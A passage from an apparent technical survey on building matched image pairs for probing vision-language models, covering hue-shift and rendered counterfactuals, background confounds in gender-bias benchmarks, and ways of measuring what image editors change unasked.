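$$(H, S, V) \rightarrow (H', S, V)$$

and outside it every pixel stays the same. The pattern of highlights and shadows is mostly in $S$ and $V$, so the strawberry keeps its seeds, its shine and its outline.

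A hue shift can turn a red pixel with red, green and blue levels of 200, 40 and 40 into a blue one with levels of 40, 40 and 200. Its saturation and value stay the same, but on an ordinary screen it gives off less than half as much light, because blue contributes little to brightness. A yellow version would give off almost four times as much as the red. So a hue shift also makes the strawberry look darker or lighter. Unlike with a generative editor, the experimenter can calculate this side effect beforehand, or reduce it by using a colour system designed to keep lightness constant, such as CIELAB.

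### Visual CounterFact

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) used hue shifts and resizing to test whether VLMs answer from the picture or from what they learned in training. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains 575 recoloured images and 877 resized ones, each paired with its original.

The researchers started with objects that have a typical colour. Some came from a dataset in which people had listed the attributes of everyday things, and an object qualified if at least 30% of people named the same colour. GPT-4o suggested further objects and their typical colours. The researchers then looked on Google Images for three photographs of each object on a white background. A white background has no surfaces, such as wet asphalt, that would still reflect the original colour after the object is recoloured. GPT-4o scored each photograph on object, colour, background and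 realism, and the researchers kept the best one for each of 575 objects, 218 of which are animals.

To choose the new colour, they asked LLaVA-Next what colour the object was, then picked at random from the five common colours to which the model gave the lowest probability. They excluded colours too close to the original, such as orange for a red object. SAM 2 traced the object's outline, and a program changed the hue inside it. Shifting the hue of a grey or black object barely changes how it looks, so they wrote separate rules for those colours.

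For the size images, GPT-4o estimated the height and width of each object, and the researchers paired objects whose estimated sizes (height times width) differed by at least a factor of ten. The original image shows the larger object at 250 by 250 pixels and the smaller one at 80 by 80. The altered image swaps these sizes, so that, for example, a fly is bigger than a strawberry. Both objects touch the same dashed line, so the small one is less likely to look like a large one far away. As a side effect of the resizing, the shrunken object covers about a tenth of its former area, so it loses fine detail and fills fewer visual tokens.

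### What the models answered

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked three VLMs two kinds of question: "What color is this strawberry?", which calls for looking at the picture, and "What color are most strawberries?", which calls for general knowledge. These are the percentages of correct answers about colour:

| VLM | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
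| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.09 | 81.74 | 84.17 | 37.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.22 | 83.65 | 87.13 | 47.48 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.78 | 82.61 | 84.52 | 43.30 |

The "this" columns are a check on the edit. Accuracy hardly fell on the recoloured images, so the hue shift left both the objects and their new colours recognisable. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between neighbouring shades, such as gold and orange.

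On the "most" questions, the picture of a blue strawberry led the models to answer that most strawberries are blue. The size images had an even stronger effect, cutting Qwen2-VL's accuracy on "most" questions from 96.64% to 23.15%. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that visual input often overrides a model's stored knowledge. That seems right as a description of the answers, but the comparison with the original images is weaker than it looks. A model shown a red strawberry can answer "red" from memory or from the picture, so the 84.17% doesn't measure how well LLaVA-Next recalls typical colours. Asking the same question without a picture would have measured that. The models may also have treated a question that came with a picture as a question about the picture.

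The researchers then used the logit lens to see which answer was more probable at each layer. In LLaVA-Next, the typical colour often gained probability in the middle and later layers before the colour in the picture became more probable near the end. The more probable colour changed at least once in 58% of the colour examples for LLaVA-Next, compared with 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, the changes were more often towards the typical colour than away from it. The account of a late switch from memory to the picture therefore fits LLaVA-Next much better than the other two models.

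### Steering between memory and picture

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal state to push its answers in some direction. Golovanevsky and colleagues computed one for each layer $l$ by giving the model the same altered image with each of the two questions:

$$s^{(l)} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_{i,\text{this}}^{(l)} - h_{i,\text{most}}^{(l)}\right)$$

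Here $h$ is the activation at layer $l$'s MLP block for the last token of the prompt, and $D$ is the number of examples. Adding $s^{(l)}$ to the last token's state should push the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it should push the answer towards memory. Both interventions were applied over stretches of 4 to 12 consecutive layers.

On average over the three models, adding the vector switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the typical attribute to the one in the picture. Subtracting it switched only about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers back. In LLaVA-Next, steering on the colour task increased attention to the image tokens by up to 40%, while changing "most" to "this" in the question increased it by 13%.

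These success rates apply to examples the model originally got wrong, and to the layers where steering worked best. The vectors were averages over the same dataset, so the rates on new images may be lower.

In this experiment, the image edit only ensures that the two questions have different answers. Both runs use the same blue strawberry, so any side effects of the hue shift are in both and largely cancel out. The vector represents the difference between "this" and "most". If a researcher instead uses the red and blue strawberries as the clean and corrupted runs for activation patching, the side effects no longer cancel.

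### Editing a scene and rendering it again

An experimenter can build the scene in a 3D program to make changes that a hue shift can't, such as putting a mug behind a book. The program stores every object's shape, material and position, along with the lights and the camera. The experimenter changes one entry and renders the scene again to produce the second image. The program works out the new shadows and reflections and which objects hide which, so a car changed from red to green also gets a green reflection on the wet road.

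The best-known dataset of this kind is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which has 100,000 scenes rendered in Blender. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Each question is also a small program that runs on the scene description. For example, the program for "How many red things are there?" takes the scene, keeps the red objects and counts them. After an edit, the same program gives the new right answer, so no person or language model has to judge it. CLEVR does not consist of matched pairs, and it shifts the lights and the camera slightly at random in every image, so anyone making a pair has to save those positions and reuse them.

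Researchers have often preferred even simpler images for patching. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* draws flat shapes in six colours on a white three-by-three grid, with no shadows or overlaps. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that it uses controlled images because causal analysis requires pairs that differ in exactly one factor. It uses 100 pairs for each type of image.

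Game engines have made more realistic scenes practical. *PUG* (2023), from Meta, describes datasets rendered in Unreal Engine at about one second per image. One contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, or 215,040 images. With an elephant and a camel each shown both on a road and in a museum, for example, an experimenter can measure the interaction between a concept and its surroundings, which a single edit can't separate from the concept's own effect.

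*SpaRRTa* (2026) also uses Unreal Engine, with real-time ray tracing, which follows rays of light through the scene to compute reflections and the light that surfaces cast on one another. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added simple Python commands for placing, moving and removing objects in scenes made by professional artists. It also reports how far away each object is and how much of it is hidden, including parts outside the frame. An experimenter who moves a pedestrian in front of a bicycle can therefore measure exactly how much more of the bicycle is hidden.

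### A rendered tunnel as a test of depth

In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) used rendering to separate an object's distance from its height in the picture. The two are usually linked in photographs, because the farther of two objects standing on the ground appears higher. A VLM could therefore answer "Which is farther away?" by checking which object is higher. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of real images, this rule gives the right answer to 80.9% of depth questions and the wrong answer to only 10.7%.

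Their benchmark, SpatialTunnel, shows two objects inside a corridor that looks the same above and below the camera's line of sight. An object can be anywhere on the floor, walls or ceiling. The program holds the depth of both objects fixed and moves each one around the tunnel through 16 positions, which gives 256 arrangements with the same right answer. The VLM has to say whether one object is closer to the camera than the other, and its score is the probability it gives to the right answer when choosing between yes and no:

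| VLM | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.565 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.776 | 0.360 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.816 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.948 | 0.880 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to rely heavily on height, since it does worse than chance when height is misleading. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B is affected only a little. Comparing photographs would have made this less clear. Qwen3-VL-235B was right on 73.3% of the EmbSpatial-Bench questions where the height rule works and 41.7% of those where it fails, but on 98.1% and 90.8% in CV-Bench-3D, another benchmark. Photographs in which the farther object is lower may be difficult for other reasons, such as the apparent size of the objects or one partly covering the other.

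The tunnel has its own confound. If the nearer object stands on the floor, nothing farther away can appear lower, so whenever height is misleading, the nearer object must be on a wall or the ceiling. VLMs have probably seen few pictures like that. The 256 arrangements allow a fairer comparison, in which the nearer object stays halfway up a wall and the farther one moves from the ceiling to the floor. In this comparison, the height rule works when the farther object is on the ceiling, which is the stranger of the two pictures.

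### Control over the image is not enough

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, re-rendered 50 scenes of coloured shapes in two versions, swapping only the objects' colours in one and only their positions in the other. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked which of two objects is closer to a third, the colour swap changed 41.0% of its answers and the position swap changed 48.6%. They conclude that the model confuses where an object is with what it looks like.

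The pairs are very clean, but the questions name objects by colour, for example "Which is closer to the magenta cube: the purple sphere or the cyan cube?" Wang and Gao describe asking the same questions about every version. After the colour swap, the magenta cube may be in a different place or may no longer exist, so a new answer can be correct. The 41.0% is therefore poor evidence of confusion. The position swap is more informative. It changed only 7.3% of the answers about whether one object was to the left of, right of, in front of or behind another, although many of those answers should have changed.

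### What known operations cost

The main drawback is the small number of concepts. Visual CounterFact covers colour and relative size, and the same simple operations could add little more than position, brightness and rotation. Rendering can change anything in the scene description, but someone must first model it. Turning a wooden chair into a metal one means selecting another material, while making a rider get down and feed the horse requires figures with joints, suitable poses and clothes that hang properly.

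Results on rendered images may also not carry over to photographs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a gap between synthetic and real data, and *PUG* suggests how large it could be. It tested eleven image classifiers that were right on 63% to 86% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and none exceeded 57% on rendered objects, whichever property varied. Part of that drop must come from the unusual angles, sizes and lighting in the test.

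Other evidence is more encouraging. *BYO-Eval* (2025) compared VLMs' predictions on 80 real and synthetic images and found correlations above 0.9 for six of eight models. Min and colleagues measured how consistently each model's internal state shifts in one direction between "close" and "far". Models with more consistent shifts on the tunnel images also did better on real images where the height rule fails, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 on two benchmarks.

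Rendering can also leave traces. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, rendered 500 scenes, each with one normal image and ten that break a physical rule, for example by omitting a shadow or leaving an object in mid-air. They made some violations by changing the scene and others by pasting together parts of separate renderings, which can leave faint halos and small shifts in colour. After training on these images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.0% at naming the violation in new scenes (macro-F1, which counts every category equally). It scored 52.4% with unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting, and 40.8% when the same kinds of violation were made by a method not used in training. The model had evidently learned to recognise the method as well as the violation.

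A VLM that has never trained on such images can't have learned this shortcut, but a halo in every corrupted image could still affect a patching map. For a matched pair, re-rendering the whole scene is safer than pasting. The renderer's random seed should also stay the same, as it does within each of Esfahani and colleagues' pairs. Many renderers estimate light by random sampling, so a new seed changes the noise in the image.

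Even a perfect hue shift from red to blue makes a strawberry look strange as well as changing its colour. In Visual CounterFact the change always goes from the expected colour to an unexpected one, so a component that responds to anything out of place will look like one that handles colour. This isn't a problem for Golovanevsky and colleagues' question, which requires a conflict between memory and picture. To study colour itself, an experimenter could compare a blue strawberry with a purple one, since both are strange, or recolour things that have no typical colour, such as cars and mugs.

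## Do differences in the background change what models answer?

Golovanevsky and colleagues let the background vary when they pair real photographs because they expect image encoders to tolerate small changes of context. Wang and colleagues, who edit inside a mask, object that retrieved or generated pairs may also differ in the background or the main object, which adds "extraneous disturbances" to the analysis. Neither argument is based on an experiment that changes only the background. Others have run such experiments, mostly to study bias or robustness, and their results suggest that each side is right about some pairs. The most important factor is whether the background differences are related to the target concept.

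### Unrelated and correlated differences

Take a set of pairs like NOTICE's puppy and goat. Let $D_i$ be how far the lead of "puppy" over "goat" falls in pair $i$ when the goat photograph replaces the puppy photograph. If we ignore interactions and assume that the animal has the same effect in every pair,

$$D_i = \tau + b_i$$

where $\tau$ is the effect of the animal and $b_i$ the effect of everything else that differs. The average over $n$ pairs is then

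$$\bar D = \tau + \beta + e$$

Here $\beta$ is the long-run average of $b_i$. The last term, $e$, is random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $b_i$ across pairs. Adding pairs shrinks $e$ but does not change $\beta$.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that the animal counts for 4 points and that a fence anywhere in the picture moves the model 2 points towards "goat".

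| Photographs with a fence | Average effect measured | Random error, 500 pairs | Random error, 50,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of goats, 30% of puppies | 4.0 | ±0.06 | ±0.006 |
| 60% of goats, 10% of puppies | 5.0 | ±0.05 | ±0.005 |

In the first row, a fence is as likely to appear beside the puppy as beside the goat, so its effects cancel. In the second row they don't cancel, and a hundred times as many pairs make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. In a patching map, a head that carries only information about the fence would have an average effect of 0 in the first case and up to 1 in the second.

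Unrelated differences should therefore average out across the 500 pairs in NOTICE, but only when the result is an average of signed numbers. If a researcher counts changed answers instead, a push towards "goat" and a push towards "puppy" both count as changes, so they add up rather than cancel. Selecting pairs can also prevent the cancelling. If the researcher keeps only pairs on which the model's answer changes, pairs with a fence beside the goat will remain more often than pairs with a fence beside the puppy, so the background becomes correlated with the animal even though the two were unrelated in the full set.

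### Correlated backgrounds in COCO

Gender is a useful case because people have labelled it in many photographs, and men and women tend to appear in different places. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) grouped COCO's photographs by caption and found men over-represented in sport, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. They then covered every person with a black box and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the picture. It reached an AUC of 63.4%, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman in the correct order. A classifier that could see the people reached only 71.9%, so the background held a good part of the information that the classifier could use.

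Next they showed how this affects a common test of gender bias in CLIP. The test gives CLIP a caption without gendered words and checks whether the images it retrieves show more men or more women. The score, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio between the over-represented gender's share of the results and its share of the dataset. On a set with equal numbers of men and women, a score of 0.24 means that about 64% of the results show one gender.

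Smith and colleagues compared CLIP with a random ranking and with a simple word-matching program that retrieves captions sharing words with the query. The program never sees an image or a gendered word, so they call it theoretically fair. These are the scores on a subset of COCO balanced by gender:

| Ranking | First 25 results | First 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Word matching | 0.25 | 0.18 |
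| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The random ranking scores above zero only by chance, and its score halves when the number of results quadruples, as expected from the $\sqrt{n}$ in the formula. The word-matching score falls much less, because a query about skateboarding retrieves skateboarders, and most skateboarders in COCO are men. Having equal numbers of men and women overall doesn't prevent this, because the imbalance is within each activity.

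CLIP's score is almost the same as that of a program that can't have a gender bias. Two systems can reach the same score for different reasons, so the score can't show whether CLIP is biased.

To remove the correlation, Smith and colleagues made GENSYNTH, a contrast set in which each scene appears once with a man and once with a woman. They cropped the person out of the photograph, had InstructPix2Pix edit the crop with instructions like "Turn this person into a woman", and put the edited crop back. Editing the whole photograph at once had given worse results. An automatic filter compared each edited person with real ones in CLIP's embedding space, and 3,973 of 11,541 photographs had an acceptable edit for both genders.

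On the first 25 results, CLIP's bias score was 0.27 for the original photographs and 0.23 for GENSYNTH. Across five versions of CLIP, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.29 on the originals and from 0.22 to 0.24 on the edited set. Smith and colleagues conclude that background and other spurious associations, rather than gender itself, largely explain the bias that such tests report. The drop in the scores is too small to support "largely". Part of the drop may also come from GENSYNTH's use of a male and a female version of each scene. Both versions match the same caption about equally well, so they tend to be retrieved together, which keeps the results close to half men and half women and reduces chance variation. The editor may also have added bias. Smith and colleagues give the example of an instruction to make someone more feminine that produces pink clothes. Their evidence that COCO's backgrounds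 are correlated with gender is much stronger than their estimate of how much this correlation affects measured bias.

### Disturbing the background on purpose

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues kept the people unchanged and edited the rest of each image. They used COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, four benchmarks of real photographs with gender labels that together contain about 50,000 images.

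They first trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. The colour classifier received the image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the lighting classifier a similar grid of averaged colour and brightness values, the object classifier only a list of detected objects, and the background classifier the image with the person blacked out. These are the percentages they predicted correctly, where guessing gives 50%:

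| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

The object figures of 70.6% to 81.3% are less alarming than they look, because some of the effect must come from clothes, which most people would count as part of the person. An example object list in the paper includes a skirt. The last column is a better guide to the background and agrees fairly well with what Smith and colleagues found.

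Hirota and colleagues then asked six VLMs 81 questions about each person's character, skills and suitability for various jobs, such as "Is the person in this image friendly?" The models could answer yes, no or unsure. The bias score, YGap, is the share of yes answers for men minus the share for women. The researchers measured it again after four kinds of change, each at three strengths:

- shifting the hue of the image
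- making the image lighter or darker
- blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, but never the people
- blurring everything except the person

People shown 200 of the strongly altered images still identified the gender correctly at least 99.5% of the time, so the changes had not hidden it.

The reported measure is the relative change in the score:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M - M'}{M}\right|$$

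where $M$ is the score on the original images and $M'$ the score on the altered ones. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1% on average over the four benchmarks. On COCO-gender, even the weakest blur changed it by 165.84%. Lighting never changed a VLM's score by as much as 10%, and hue usually had a small effect. Hirota and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks capture responses to spurious features rather than gender bias.

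#### How large the shifts are

The percentages depend on the starting score, which is often tiny. Here are the scores on COCO-gender in percentage points. A negative score means the model answered yes more often about women.

| VLM | Original | Strong lighting change | 10% of objects masked | Weak blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.69 | −3.62 | −3.22 | −3.88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.13 | −1.04 | −1.48 | −3.01 |
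| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.80 | 2.90 | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | −0.92 | −0.84 | −1.19 | −2.53 |
| EAGLE-8B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The 165.84% change is a shift of 1.9 percentage points. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the median shift from weak blur was about a quarter of a point, and three shifts exceeded one point. The tables don't include margins of error for these scores. Hirota and colleagues also point out that Qwen2-VL went from least biased on FACET to second most biased when they masked more objects. Its first place had meant little, because it was less biased than two other models by under a tenth of a point.

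How much the background matters depends on the size of the effect being measured. A shift of 1.9 points is important when measuring a gap of 1.1, but it would matter much less in a patching experiment where the concept changes nearly every answer.

#### What caused the shifts

The models may have reacted to the blur or black patches themselves rather than to the loss of the background. For blur, there is some evidence against this. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found VLMs fairly robust to common image corruptions, including blur, presumably because such images are frequent in the training data. Portrait lenses also produce a blurred background behind a sharp person. The concern is greater for black patches, because they don't resemble anything in an ordinary photograph and some may have covered clothing.

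$\Delta$ uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the shifts. Hirota and colleagues also tested five versions of CLIP with MaxSkew, which does. On all four benchmarks, masking 10% of the objects lowered every version's score, and weak blur raised it. If the background had been the source of the measured bias, blurring it should have lowered the score. Perhaps blur makes the person more prominent, or the backgrounds had been offsetting a bias triggered by the person. The drop from masking is what one would expect if objects contribute to the bias, though removing some of the clothes from the image could have the same effect.

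The small effect of lighting fits Hirota and colleagues' theory that a feature unrelated to gender can't distort the comparison, which is a version of the averaging argument. But the lighting changes were also mild, at most 30 steps on a scale of 255, so they might not have affected the models' answers even if lighting had been strongly correlated with gender. The argument also assumes that the alteration preserves the overall mix of backgrounds, which blurring them all clearly doesn't. A cleaner experiment would randomly swap backgrounds between photographs of men and women. This would break the correlation but keep the backgrounds sharp, although cutting people out creates seams.

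Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editors because image generators have gender stereotypes of their own, which could contaminate a study of gender bias, and because they may alter several features when asked to alter one. Since no benchmark can be free of spurious features, they recommend that researchers publish each bias score with its sensitivity to changes in those features. They would have more trust in a score of 0.05 that changes by 10% than in a score of 0.03 that changes by 50%.

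This is good advice, but the sensitivity should be in percentage points, because a relative measure penalises models whose bias is close to zero. The suggested composite score, $M(1+\alpha\Delta)$ with $\Delta$ as a fraction, partly fixes this, because when $M$ is positive the score equals the bias plus $\alpha$ times the absolute shift. But $\alpha$ has to be chosen carefully. In the paper's example, the steadier model gets the better composite score only if $\alpha$ is above 2.

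### Removing objects that the question doesn't mention

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, tested whether removing background objects changes models' answers to ordinary visual questions. For a question about the colour of a surfboard, for example, removing the person next to it shouldn't change the answer. They took questions from VQA v2 on which all ten annotators had given the same answer, then used a generative inpainting model, older than diffusion models, to erase every instance of one object mentioned in neither the question nor the answer. To limit damage, they removed only objects that covered less than 10% of the image and barely overlapped with anything the question mentioned. This gave 108,239 edited test cases.

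| VQA model | Correct on originals, % | Answers changed, % | Right to wrong, % | Wrong to right, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.21 | 17.89 | 7.44 | 6.93 |
| SAAA (attention) | 70.26 | 7.85 | 3.47 | 2.79 |
| SNMN (modular) | 66.04 | 6.52 | 2.85 | 2.55 |

In one example, the models named a balloon's colour correctly only after a pink umbrella disappeared. In another, removing the ball from a soccer field made all three models answer "tennis".

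Agarwal and colleagues treat changes from wrong to right answers as the best evidence that models relied on the removed objects. The models choose among 3,000 answers, so if an edit only scrambled the CNN+LSTM model's output, the model should switch from wrong to right in about 0.013% of cases. That baseline is far too low, because on a yes/no question, a model that was wrong and switches to the other of those two answers must be right. Any small disturbance could cause that switch when the model was nearly undecided, whether or not it used the object.

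Bad edits explain few of the changes. Three people checked 4,960 cases in which at least one model had changed its answer, and in 91.3% all three agreed that the original answer was still right. General instability in the models is a more serious alternative explanation. For the CNN+LSTM model, erasing an object that covered less than 1% of the image turned about 7% of answers from right to wrong, and erasing one that covered 9–10% turned 8.7%. One might expect a larger difference if the objects' content were driving the changes.

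Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, show that later VLMs can change their answers even when the content of an image stays the same. They shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and moved the strip cut off at one edge to the other. Five open VLMs each changed 4% to 8% of their answers, GPT-4o changed 8%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 7%. In one case, a two-pixel shift changed a "yes" about two butterflies to a "no".

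These rates are close to the 6.5% and 7.9% that Agarwal and colleagues found for their two better models. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Rosenfeld and colleagues used NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult questions. But it shows that a count of changed answers needs a baseline from the same model and questions. Shifting the image by a few pixels is an easy way to get one, and a placebo edit that erases a patch of empty wall would be better still.

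### Evidence from newer models

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much VLMs depend on context in real photographs. For each object, GPT-4 lists cues, which are things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. For each cue, a detector ranks photographs of the object by how clearly the cue is present, and *SpurLens* asks the VLM whether it sees the object in the top-ranked and bottom-ranked photographs. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Averaged over the objects in COCO, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it.

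Cues also made the models report objects that weren't there. Llama 3.2 reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. Hosseini and colleagues found significant dependence on context in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026.

The 20-point gap probably overstates the effect of context. The study reports only the most influential cue for each object, from an initial list of 32, and picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect. Matched photographs also often differ in more than context. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, might be smaller or partly hidden behind boxes.

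Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, instead kept each photograph and added objects to it. They took 4,050 pictures with one clear subject and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to insert one to four objects. Some objects belonged with the subject, such as a cage near a bird. Others belonged with a different class, such as a cage near a vehicle, or with no specific class, such as a television. People checked the results, and the researchers either had the model redo the failed edits or dropped them.

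Conflicting objects lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the most, while objects that belonged with the subject lowered it little or not at all. The editor may have altered the subject slightly each time, but it presumably did so for all three kinds of object, so each kind is a rough control for the others. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that models respond to what the background means and not only to the fact that it changed. Matching objects may also push the model towards the right answer, but this effect is hard to see when the model is already right.

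Together, these results count against the assumption that encoders make context harmless. A researcher with matched photographs can check for background differences by blacking out the puppies and goats and training a classifier to tell the two sets apart from what is left. If it can't, the remaining differences are probably close to random and will average out in a large sample. If it can, the pairs need better matching or an edit that keeps the background fixed.

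Even with the background fixed, however, the setting can affect a model's answers, because the edited object may not belong there. A masked edit that turns every puppy into a goat leaves the goats on lawns and in living rooms, where goats are rare. Every corrupted image then shows something out of place, as with the blue strawberries. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 VLMs and found that recognition gets markedly worse when objects appear in unexpected settings or are missing from expected ones. Starting half the pairs from photographs of goats and editing them into puppies would make unexpected settings equally common for both animals.

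## How much do image editors change unasked, and can it be measured?

An object's setting can affect a VLM's answers, so researchers who edit an image need to know what else the editing model changes. *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit on photographs in which people had outlined the region each edit concerned. On average, pixels inside the outline changed only 2.3 times as much as pixels outside it. Ignoring small differences raised the ratio to 7.7, so much of the change outside the outline was slight and scattered.

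### Kinds of unintended change

Slight changes may be harmless, but some edits also change things that a VLM could easily notice. It helps to sort them by kind:

- **Colour and lighting drift.** A request to remove a sign can shift the lighting of the entire scene, according to Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*.
- **Altered texture.** Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025), in *EditInspector*, show an edit that turned a teardrop-shaped hole into a star but also changed the look of the wall around it.
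- **Shifted geometry.** In an example from Hong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *DLEBench*, an editor had to make a blue dustpan red and drew a deep red scoop more like a snow shovel.
- **Changed identity.** Another editor had to turn a woman's red scarf green. It also turned a man standing nearby into a woman in a green cloak.
- **Lost or added small objects.** When the dustpan became a scoop, the broom beside it disappeared.
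- **Invisible traces of the generator.** Google's editors put a hidden watermark, SynthID, into every picture they return. The original photograph doesn't have it.

A watermark probably changes few answers, but it appears in every corrupted image and no clean one, so averaging over images won't remove its effect on a patching map.

### Measuring change outside the mask

The usual way to measure preservation is to mask out the edited region and compare the remaining pixels. The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which starts from the mean squared error. If $x_p$ and $x'_p$ are the values of pixel $p$ before and after the edit, and there are $N$ pixels outside the mask,

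$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p (x_p - x'_p)^2 \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ between them:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

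The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

Suppose the background is a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 255. Here is what three different changes would do to it:

| Change | MSE | PSNR, dB | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 5 levels brighter | 25 | 34.2 | 0.999 |
| A bird of 32 by 32 pixels, 100 levels darker than the sky, vanishes | 10 | 38.0 | at least 0.998 |
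| A picture full of railings moves sideways by one pixel | 2,000 | 15.1 | about 0.6 |

The bars and gaps of the railings are each five pixels wide and differ by 100 levels. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the pixels at both edges of every bar, which is one pixel in five. Nobody would notice the shift, but it gets by far the worst scores. Removing the bird gets the best PSNR of the three changes because the bird covers only a thousandth of the picture, yet it is the only change that would alter the answer to "Is there a bird?"

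A third measure, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the internal features. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. LPIPS usually tolerates small shifts better than PSNR does, but it also averages over the picture, so the bird still barely affects the score. EDCT's edit check aligns the two pictures before comparing them, which corrects for the shift in the railings. To detect the bird, a researcher could record the size of the largest connected patch of changed pixels instead of an average.

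All these measures also penalise changes that the edit requires, such as a car's new reflection on wet asphalt.

### Asking for nothing, and undoing the edit

Another way to test an editor is to make requests for which the right result is known. Researchers who build counterfactual image models, which generate what a picture would have looked like if some attribute had been different, have derived such tests from Pearl's theory of counterfactuals. Write $E(x, a)$ for the result of setting an attribute of picture $x$ to the value $a$, and suppose that the attribute is $a$ to begin with:

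- Composition: an edit that asks for nothing returns the same picture, $E(x, a) = x$.
- Effectiveness: after the edit to $a'$, a separate classifier finds the value $a'$ in the picture.
- Reversibility: undoing the edit restores the original, $E(E(x, a'), a) = x$.

A generator can't be expected to reproduce an image exactly, so in practice one measures the distance between the two images that should match. Repeating the null edit, say, ten times can also show whether small errors build up.

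An editor that always returns the original picture passes the composition and reversibility tests perfectly, so effectiveness must be tested too. An editor could pass all three tests and still make unrequested changes, for example by darkening the street whenever it turns a car green and lightening it again whenever it turns a car red. A modern editor might also detect an empty request and copy the picture, in which case the null edit wouldn't measure what real edits change unasked. Reversibility is also hard to test on removals, because an editor that receives only the picture without the dog has no information about which dog to put back.

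Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, measured composition and effectiveness and added minimality, meaning that the picture should change no more than the edit requires. They compared several kinds of generator on handwritten digits, faces and brain scans. Hierarchical variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into several layers of codes from coarse to fine, did best on most datasets and measures. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small, were each trained on one kind of picture with labelled attributes, and didn't take written requests. The tests would work on any current editor, but the task lists of GEditBench v2 and DLEBench, two of the 2026 benchmarks, don't include a null edit.

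### How well recent editors preserve a picture

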